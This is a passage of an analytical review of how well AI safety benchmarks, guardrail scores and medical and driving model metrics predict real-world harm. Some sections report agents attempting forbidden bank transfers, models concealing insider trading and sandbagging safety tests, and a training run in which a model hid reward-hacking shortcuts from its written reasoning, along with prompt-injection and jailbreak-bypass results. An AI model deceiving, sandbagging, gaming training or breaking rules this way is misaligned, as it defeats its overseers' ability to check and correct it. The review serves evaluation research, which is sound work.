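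| Model | Safe records cleared (R-Judge) | Planted instructions resisted (InjecAgent) | Safety score on harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint last) |

A buyer who used only AgentHarm would choose Llama 3.1 8B, which is last or nearly last on the other two benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe, and a small model may score well partly because it lacks the skill to finish. Llama 3.1 8B's InjecAgent score of 0.32 is also uncertain, because it covers only the 116 of 300 cases in which the model gave a valid output. Counting the invalid outputs as successful attacks would lower the score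 to 0.12, and counting them as safe would raise it to 0.74.

Wang and colleagues expected the rankings to differ because the benchmarks measure different behaviours, and they do not think the differences make any of the benchmarks invalid. It would be a mistake, however, to report any one of these scores as a measure of the agent's overall safety.

Scores on tests of the same behaviour should be correlated. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. The correlation was 0.72 after they adjusted for the models' general knowledge. This is evidence of convergent validity, since both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. This result provides little evidence about other kinds of safety, and neither R-Judge nor InjecAgent was clearly related to the jailbreak test.

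Even the 0.72 is imprecise, because it comes from only 19 models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Among the first seven models, those that were better at clearing safe records in R-Judge seemed worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction a quarter of the time. They also found no link between the safety scores and success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but a study of this size could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.6.

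In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which measures whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. Agreement between the four rankings was no better than chance, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules least often on ODCV-Bench, but AgentDojo's attacks on it succeeded 100% of the time.

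The sharpest conflict is between the two tests of planted instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and zero on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues consider the AgentDojo result a real weakness because the models ranked similarly across most of its simulated workplaces. But a fault in the set-up that affected every workplace would produce the same consistency. Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it hardly ranks them, which limits what the low W can show about disagreement.

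Desai and colleagues found weak agreement even among safety benchmarks with the same stated subject. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, two benchmarks were more likely to agree if a language model graded the answers in both than if they covered the same subject. A concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts, so Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations as proof of bad design. Weak correlations still make it unwise to assume that a model with a good score on one bias test would do well on another.

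### What the tests leave out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their makers defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of harmful requests. Testing for known risks is reasonable, but a good score does not show that other harms are unlikely. About two-thirds of the 210 benchmarks test single exchanges, so they would miss harmful answers that a user gets only by persisting over a long conversation.

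Most of the benchmarks also treat all failures alike. About 79% rely mainly or entirely on a pass or fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as trends rather than precise measurements, because they classified the benchmarks by hand.

Li and colleagues found similar gaps in 40 benchmarks for agents. Only two of the benchmarks weight failures by severity, so most would count an unnecessary notification the same as a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account. In 26, the agent has only a fixed set of tools, which makes it hard to tell whether it was safe or lacked the means to do harm. Only one benchmark uses live systems.

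### From miss rate to exposure

A miss rate also leaves out how often people make harmful requests. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction, which estimates how often a model answers a harmful request in use:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark. The shares of real requests come from WildChat, a collection of about a million exchanges between people and chatbots.

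| Category | Not refused in the test | Share of real requests | Exposures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The miss rate for sexual content is about nine times that for self-harm, but the exposure is about 1,000 times as high. The paper's main text instead gives exposures of 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. These do not follow from the formula because the two categories' refusal rates and results are swapped. The appendix lists them correctly. If the refusal rates in the main text were correct, the exposures would be about 150 for violence and 900 for sexual content, so sexual content would still have the highest exposure.

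The correction assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test requests. That may be wrong, since many real messages about sex or violence are probably milder than prompts written to test a model's limits. WildChat's users may also differ from those of a particular product. For these reasons, Yu and colleagues present the figures as rough orders of magnitude.

### Why exposure is not harm

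Even an accurate exposure figure would not measure harm. The 1.1 answers about self-harm could matter more than the 1,150 about sex, because a single answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. Many harmful answers have no effect, perhaps because the user was just curious or the information was wrong. Within one category, doubling the number of answers may also more than double the harm, for example when readers pass extremist material on to others.

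Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations might cost a chatbot company, a calculation that takes several steps beyond a benchmark score. The company's 1,000 daily users make 3.65 million requests a year. If 1% of the requests are jailbreak attempts aimed at copyrighted text, and 0.6% of those succeed, as they did against GPT-4 Turbo in one benchmark, there will be about 220 violations a year. If 0.2% of violations lead to legal action, and a typical award is $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year.

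Only the 0.6% comes from a safety benchmark. The 1% covers all jailbreak attempts, because nobody knows how many concern copyright. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, and a few awards in the millions would push the true expected cost well above $14,000. The result also measures only the company's cost, which may differ greatly from the harm to the people whose work it copied.

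Total harm also depends on the number of users. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots in simulated conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts. One OpenAI model and one Anthropic model each gave responses that were worse than "good" 12.5% of the time. The researchers then estimated a burden for each model, based on how many teenagers use the company's chatbot, how serious the situations were and how far the responses fell short. The burden was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because ChatGPT has far more teenage users. A teenager would be equally likely to get a poor response from either model, but a health authority would have more reason to worry about the OpenAI model. Yu and colleagues stress that the burden is not an estimate of how many people are harmed.

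### What a flawed benchmark leaves open

An audit can show that a score does not support a safety claim, but not that the claim is false. The weakness of F1 as a metric on R-Judge does not mean that any of the tested models is dangerous, and a model with a high BBQ score may well be unbiased. Both an assessor who concludes that a system is unsafe and a company that concludes it is safe need evidence about the system itself.

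Comparing benchmarks with one another cannot show which of them predicts harm. Two benchmarks may agree because they share a mistake, such as a grader that marks unsafe answers as safe because they are polite. To learn which benchmark predicts harm, researchers would have to compare scores with records of real incidents, and Li and colleagues found no agent benchmark whose results anyone had checked this way.

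A flawed benchmark can still reveal real faults. If an agent carries out a fraud in AgentHarm, its developer learns that the agent is capable of it and can look for the cause, even if the overall score is a poor guide to how often the agent would commit fraud in use.

### The benchmark makers' case

Benchmark makers argue that buyers and policymakers need some common measure, and that a limited one is better than each company's own tests. AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard with 24,000 prompts per language. Half of the prompts are private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the official test. The result is one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons describes the aim as a grade that "a nonexpert can actually understand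 and reason with".

AILuminate grades chatbots relative to a reference system. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a chatbot rated Good gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating responses as that system. MLCommons considers this the minimum acceptable level of safety "given the present state of the art". The standard is therefore based on what other chatbots achieve rather than on how much harm is acceptable, which is the basis for a safety target. If the reference system gave violating responses to 1% of the prompts, a chatbot that did so for 1.4% would also be rated Good, whether or not that rate was low enough for its intended use.

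MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* restricts the first version to English text conversations with users who have at most moderate knowledge, so the grade does not cover expert attackers. AIwire adds that the benchmark is meant for low-risk uses. The benchmark checks whether a chatbot gives medical advice without recommending a qualified expert, but not whether the advice is accurate. MLCommons acknowledges that a chatbot could pass by refusing to answer anything, though it thinks such a system would be unusual. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, 24 have the same gap because they measure only safety and not whether the agent does anything useful.

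Yu and colleagues find that benchmark makers widely accept that no test can guarantee safety, but that the figures they report do not always reflect this. Some papers report the share of test prompts that a model fails as the "probability" of unsafe behaviour, although that share applies only to those prompts. MLCommons tries to prevent such overstatement by requiring companies that state their grade in advertising to name the system tested, the language, the full name and version of the benchmark, and the date on which they looked up the result.

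## Experiments that measure the component and the whole system

An experiment can show whether a component's score predicts harm if it records both the score and what the whole system does. Most of these experiments are about driving, where a simulator can run the same car with different detectors and count the crashes. Similar experiments now exist for guardrails on AI agents.

### Judging a detector by the planned path

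Standard detection scores give every missed car the same weight. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed judging a detector by how much its mistakes would change the car's planned path. They trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car will go over the next few seconds, given a map and the objects around it. They ran the network on each scene twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and compared the predictions:

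score = Σ D(P(position at time t | true objects) ‖ P(position at time t | detected objects)), summed over future times t

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the second probability distribution differs from the first. A perfect detector scores zero. When the researchers deleted cars from the detections, their score got worse if the missing cars were close or fast, but the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard measure designed for driving, hardly changed.

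Philion and colleagues tested whether their score tracked danger by showing people pairs of detection errors that it and NDS ranked differently. People agreed with the new score about which errors were more dangerous in 79% of 730 answers. But some comments suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task, and the study did not measure collisions. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that scores of this kind depend on the planner, so results from different planners cannot be compared.

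### Detection scores and simulated crashes

In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its own plan, and its actions affect what happens next. Such tests have given standard detection scores more support than their critics might expect. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that a planner-based measure had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions, and that the standard scores correlated more strongly. The study used the same planner with every detector, though, and another planner might react differently to the detectors' mistakes.

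In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report how closely several detection scores tracked collision rates in their earlier simulations. The correlation was 0.70 for mean average precision, 0.81 for NDS, and 0.93 for NDS combined with their own measure, which checks that the detected outline covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. If a car overestimates the distance to a truck, it may brake too late, whereas underestimating it mostly causes delay. Squaring the correlations shows that mean average precision accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates and the combined score for 86%.

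A detection score can therefore be good evidence about which of several detectors is safest in a given car, but it is much weaker evidence about how safe the car is. If busier roads doubled every detector's collision rate, these correlations would not change.

Developers also test complete driving models without a closed loop, by comparing the planned path with the one a human driver took in a recording. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between this path error and closed-loop driving scores. One model, UniAD, had a smaller path error than most of the other models but the second-worst driving score. A newer composite measure from the NAVSIM benchmark predicted driving scores much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models.

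Even a score that counts collisions can rank a worse driving model above a better one. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of one driving model. Versions that did better on collision measures in replayed recordings tended to do worse in closed-loop driving. This may be because the other cars in a replay follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, while real drivers react to it.

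### An obstacle the model registers but does not brake for

A detector's output makes a car safer only if it changes how the car drives. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a model that receives camera images and the car's recent speed, writes out its reasoning and plans a path. The test used pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple classifier using the model's internal representation of the images could tell the two scenes apart with an AUROC of 0.998, yet 58% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle.

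The researchers then changed one input at a time. Removing the record of the car's recent speed altered the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. In another test, they took a vehicle stopped ahead of the car and turned it sideways. The share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance increased by 41 centimetres.

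Letting the model replan as it drove did not solve the problem. In 24 reconstructed scenes, adding a stationary car 40 metres ahead raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid it. In another 24 scenes, the model had to brake for a car already on the road ahead that stopped, and it hit the car in 13 of them. When Cercola and colleagues supplied the obstacle's exact position and steered the planning process away from it, without changing the model's weights, there were no collisions in those scenes. The model was able to brake, so it crashed because the image information had too little effect on the plan.

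An ordinary test on recorded drives would probably have missed this. In 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the plans touched the object. Most of these objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, so the car did not need to brake. Human drivers usually avoid the situations in which the fault appears, so recordings of their driving contain few examples.

### One driving model with and without a guard

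The most direct way to measure what a component contributes is to run the same system with and without it. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard for a driving model called TFv6 this way. The guard checks each command against five rules just before it reaches the car. One rule requires enough room to stop before any obstacle on the planned path. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that the rules allow.

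The test used 100 simulated routes on which familiar hazards had an unfamiliar appearance, with three runs on each route.

| Result | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Runs with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Runs with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Runs penalised for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |
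| Successful runs | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving Score (out of 100) | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects fell by about half, but the Driving Score barely changed. That score rewards progress along the route and deducts points for crashes and delays, so the extra delays cancelled out the reduction in crashes. A buyer who looked only at the Driving Score would conclude that the guard had almost no effect.

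The percentages are based on few collisions. In 300 runs, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9 with the guard and vehicle collisions from 14 to 10, and the second difference could easily be chance. The results without the guard came from a public leaderboard, so the runs were separate, although the weights were identical. On routes where the hazards looked familiar, the guard lowered the Driving Score from 90.2 to 86.7 because it sometimes slowed the car unnecessarily.

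### From a curated test set to a working agent

A guardrail's score can fall sharply on different test material, even before anyone connects the guardrail to an agent. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used content filter, on a curated set of agent actions. It flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless actions. On instructions from AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of the planted ones and wrongly blocked 10% of the ordinary ones. The test included only 35 planted instructions, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%, which is still well below 85%. Ray's explanation is that Llama Guard learned to recognise harmful content, and an instruction that breaks an agent's rules, such as one to send a payment to the wrong person, may contain none.

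Ray then ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes, with and without filters made from two other language models. Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes with no filter, in 30 with a filter based on a 7-billion-parameter model, and in 4 with one based on a 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model had scored higher on the curated set, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.92. Fewer attacks succeeded with the smaller model in the live test because, at the threshold Ray had chosen, it blocked 78% of the agent's attempted actions, compared with 12% for the larger one. The agent's success rate on its ordinary tasks fell from 25% to 18%.

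Blocking an action also changed what the agent did next. In a rerun of 389 matched episodes, the larger model's filter prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but a miss rate measured on a fixed list of actions cannot predict them, because the list does not change when an action is blocked.

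### Bypassed guardrails and completed harm

A request can get past a guardrail without leading to harm. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on a robot controlled by GPT-4o in a simulated home. They gave the robot 300 dangerous instructions, such as to start a fire, disguised in five different ways. They recorded separately how often each guardrail failed to intervene and how often the dangerous result followed. With no guardrail, the dangerous result followed 48% of the time.

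The last column of the table is a rough calculation of how much harm to expect if the requests that got past each guardrail were as likely to succeed as requests to an unguarded robot, and if an intervention always prevented harm.

| Guardrail | Requests that got past | Requests that led to harm | Harm expected from the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 82% | 24% | 39% |
| AgentSpec | 80% | 36% | 38% |
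| Llama Guard 3 Vision, checking the instruction text | 40% | 20% | 19% |
| MADRA | 22% | 13% | 11% |
| RoboSafe | 7% | 6% | 3% |

RoboGuard is the worst of the five in the first column, letting through twice as many requests as Llama Guard. But the rates of resulting harm were similar, at 24% for RoboGuard and 20% for Llama Guard. The researchers attribute this similarity to RoboGuard's ability to send a plan back for revision, which can steer the robot away from danger even when the guardrail does not recognise the violation at first.

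More harm occurred with RoboSafe than its bypass rate would suggest. It checks each action just before the robot performs it, so some damage may already be done when it steps in. With one of the five disguises, 4.4% of requests led to harm, although only 4.0% got past RoboSafe.

RoboSafe still allowed the least harm, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions. With RoboSafe, the robot completed 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail. A company could truthfully advertise RoboSafe's 7% bypass rate even though few people would use a robot that completes so few tasks.

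### When the outcome hides the component

A model that follows a rule when it can only reply in text can still break it when given a tool. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two language models on requests for bank transfers, under a rule that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. Llama 3.1 never broke the rule when it could only reply in text. When it had a tool for making transfers, it broke or tried to break the rule in 63% of the plainest scenarios. Mistral 7B followed the rule in the plainest scenarios but broke it in 76% of the scenarios that described the transfer as an internal adjustment.

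For one type of prompt, which required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked such transfers, and completed a violation in 41% when the software allowed them. These were separate runs, so the figures do not mean that half of the attempts failed. A bank that blocked transfers over the limit and audited only completed payments would find none over the limit, even though the model kept attempting them, and might not know that it was relying entirely on the block.

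It can be just as hard to tell which safeguard produced a good outcome. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that a guardrail itself produced 0%, 41–45% or 99% of the refusals credited to it, depending on the evaluation set-up.

### Detecting deception inside a model

Some researchers look for deception in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a linear probe on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B. A linear probe is a classifier that adds up a model's internal signals with fixed weights. The researchers then tested the probe on more realistic cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test.

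The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still concluded that this was not enough for a robust defence against deception.

Later work supports their caution. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues tested three lie-detection techniques on seven sets of true and false answers from four models. The techniques consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially when a reader could not tell from the conversation alone whether the model had lied. A probe would be most useful in these cases, because a person or another model reading the conversation would also miss the lie.

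Both studies measured detection only. How much harm a probe prevents in use also depends on what happens after it raises an alarm. The classifier that read Alpamayo-1.5's image representation had an AUROC of 0.998, close to the probe's best result, but most of the planned paths still ran into the obstacle.

### Training on the measure

A test score can also stop being good evidence of safety when developers train a model to improve that score. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases similar to those in a test of misbehaviour, and the models improved on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas was less direct but generalised better, and it cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. A good test score alone does not show which kind of training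 produced it, so a safety case that cites one should also state how closely the training resembled the test.

Google described a related problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Models in training sometimes take shortcuts, and developers can look for them by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

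Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. The penalty had also made the written reasoning less useful for finding the shortcuts that remained. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues could detect their problem because they had audits that the training had not targeted. Google likewise needed a way to find shortcuts the model had not mentioned.

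### What simulations and laboratory tests cannot show

Experimenters choose how often danger occurs. When researchers put a stationary obstacle in its lane, Alpamayo-1.5 planned a path into it 58% of the time, but this is not the crash rate of a car on the road. Estimating that rate would require knowing how often cars meet a stationary obstacle at such distances and speeds, which a simulator cannot measure. Similarly, 48% of the disguised dangerous instructions in the robot experiment led to harm, but nobody knows how many such instructions a household robot would receive.

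A simulator also contains only what its makers put into it. Philion and colleagues avoided simulators partly because they thought they gave biased estimates of real driving. In the robot experiment, a language model judged whether harm had occurred whenever the simulator could not check the result, and its mistakes would affect both the harm rate and the comparison between guardrails. None of these experiments included a safety driver who had grown bored or a reviewer who had become used to dismissing alarms.

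Rare outcomes remain hard to measure even when tests are easy to run. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to save computing power by examining in high resolution only the parts of a camera image where an unseen object would change the car's next action. The program uses the car's planner to find those parts. On about 98% of images, the car's next action was the same as it would have been if the program had examined the whole image in high resolution. This figure measures agreement with a better detector, which may also miss objects.

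Pham Cong and colleagues also tested braking in closed-loop simulation, where different versions of the detection software had between 2 and 8 preventable collisions in 465 runs each. If the runs were independent, two equally safe versions would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. They present these results as evidence about braking behaviour, not driving safety.

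## Systems in use: test scores compared with outcomes

Records from hospitals and roads can supply some of what simulations leave out, and a few systems have enough published evidence to compare their test results with what happened later.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised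 alerts in 18% of stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

Epic's calculation was correct, but it used a different definition of sepsis from the researchers', as one of them explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the researcher called imprecise and not clinically meaningful. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors had already recognized the problem. Hospitals wanted warning of sepsis that nobody had noticed, and the AUROC did not measure that.

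Test conditions also failed to match conditions of use. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Conditions could also change within one hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

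### A better model with many false alerts

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It is trained on each hospital's records, using a clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the test supported Epic's figure. It also performed better than the first version at every site.

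The table shows how this affected staff. At each site, the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | Alerts per case caught within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 26 |
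| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 21 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than a flagged patient in Oregon. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the visits analysed at MetroHealth, compared with 6.4% in Oregon. The thresholds also differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's.

The fifth column affects how the 60% should be interpreted. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of the Michigan cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% amounts to catching about 42% of all cases.

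The AUROCs in the table also count each hospital stay as a single prediction, based on whether the model's score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began. But staff receive alerts one at a time and have to decide whether the patient needs attention now. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, the AUROC in Michigan fell from 0.82 to 0.75. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* found a larger drop at another site, from 0.86 to 0.62.

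Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces their number but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. The model can therefore help patients only if nurses still respond to the one useful alert in 20 or 30. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether nurses did. They recorded deaths but did not design the study to show whether the model prevented any. The study therefore did not test whether correct alerts led to better treatment.

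### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has few specialists who can spot the damage early. Google developed a model that detects this damage in photographs of the eye. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the model was more than 90% accurate and could in principle return a result within ten minutes, while a specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses who used the model in 11 Thai clinics.

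The model was designed to reject unclear photographs, which protects its accuracy. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also ran on remote computers, so nurses had to upload each image. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, and that one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

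Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes, 200 retinal specialists and a target of screening 60% of those people each year, according to MIT Technology Review. If clinics met the target and a fifth of the patients screened had unreadable images, each specialist would receive roughly 2,700 extra referrals a year. An accuracy figure that leaves out rejected images would not reflect these referrals. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how Google's researchers changed the procedure during the study, and specialists began to review unreadable images with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

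Nothing in this account suggests that the model often misread the photographs it accepted. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) tested it on 7,651 patients in Thailand's screening programme at about the same time and reported 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. The model performed well, but the images, internet connections and referral process limited what the system as a whole could do.

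Newer studies from India give reasons both to trust such models and to test each one separately. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients whom Google's model had screened. The model detected 97.0% of severe cases, with a false-positive rate of 3.6%. It had graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so Brant and colleagues put the rate of clinically important misses at zero.

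Several of the researchers work for Google, but they checked the model after its release and published the result, which few developers do. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested several models for Indian public clinics and found recall from 60% to 98% and false-positive rates from 4% to 86%. The model that did best on most measures had a recall of only 68%, so a clinic that bought it because of Google's results would miss nearly a third of the patients it was trying to find.

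Poor photographs are a problem in the United States as well as Thailand. MDedge reports an American study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Medical assistants took the primary care photographs, and a trained photographer took the others.

### A trial of radiologists working with AI

The strongest evidence on AI in medical screening comes from a trial that tested radiologists and AI together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system assigned each woman's X-rays to one or two radiologists and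 helped them find suspicious areas.

The main measure was interval cancers, cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The counts in the first two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |
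| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (called sensitivity in medicine) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. The result supports the claim that screening with AI is not much worse on this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women for an 80% chance of confirming it.

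The rise in recall was statistically significant, but it does not show by itself that women were better off. Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so each extra cancer found at screening raises it, whether or not finding it helps the patient. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have come to light only later, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those women would do them no good.

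This design tests several links directly. The women were ordinary screening patients, so the AI was tested under the conditions in which it would be used, at least in Sweden. The radiologists acted on its output as they would in practice. An interval cancer counts as a miss by the AI and the radiologists together, so there was no need to assume that their mistakes are independent. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group was healthier to begin with. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that reading workload fell by 44%, so the benefit did not come from extra work.

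Counting interval cancers measures harm more directly than an AUROC does, but the trial does not show whether fewer women die or how many receive unnecessary treatment. It enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, so later versions of the software need separate evidence, as do countries with different screening routines. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of marking suspicious areas from the benefit of choosing which X-rays get a second reader, so a hospital that adopted only one of these could not count on the same result.

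### The Uber crash in Tempe

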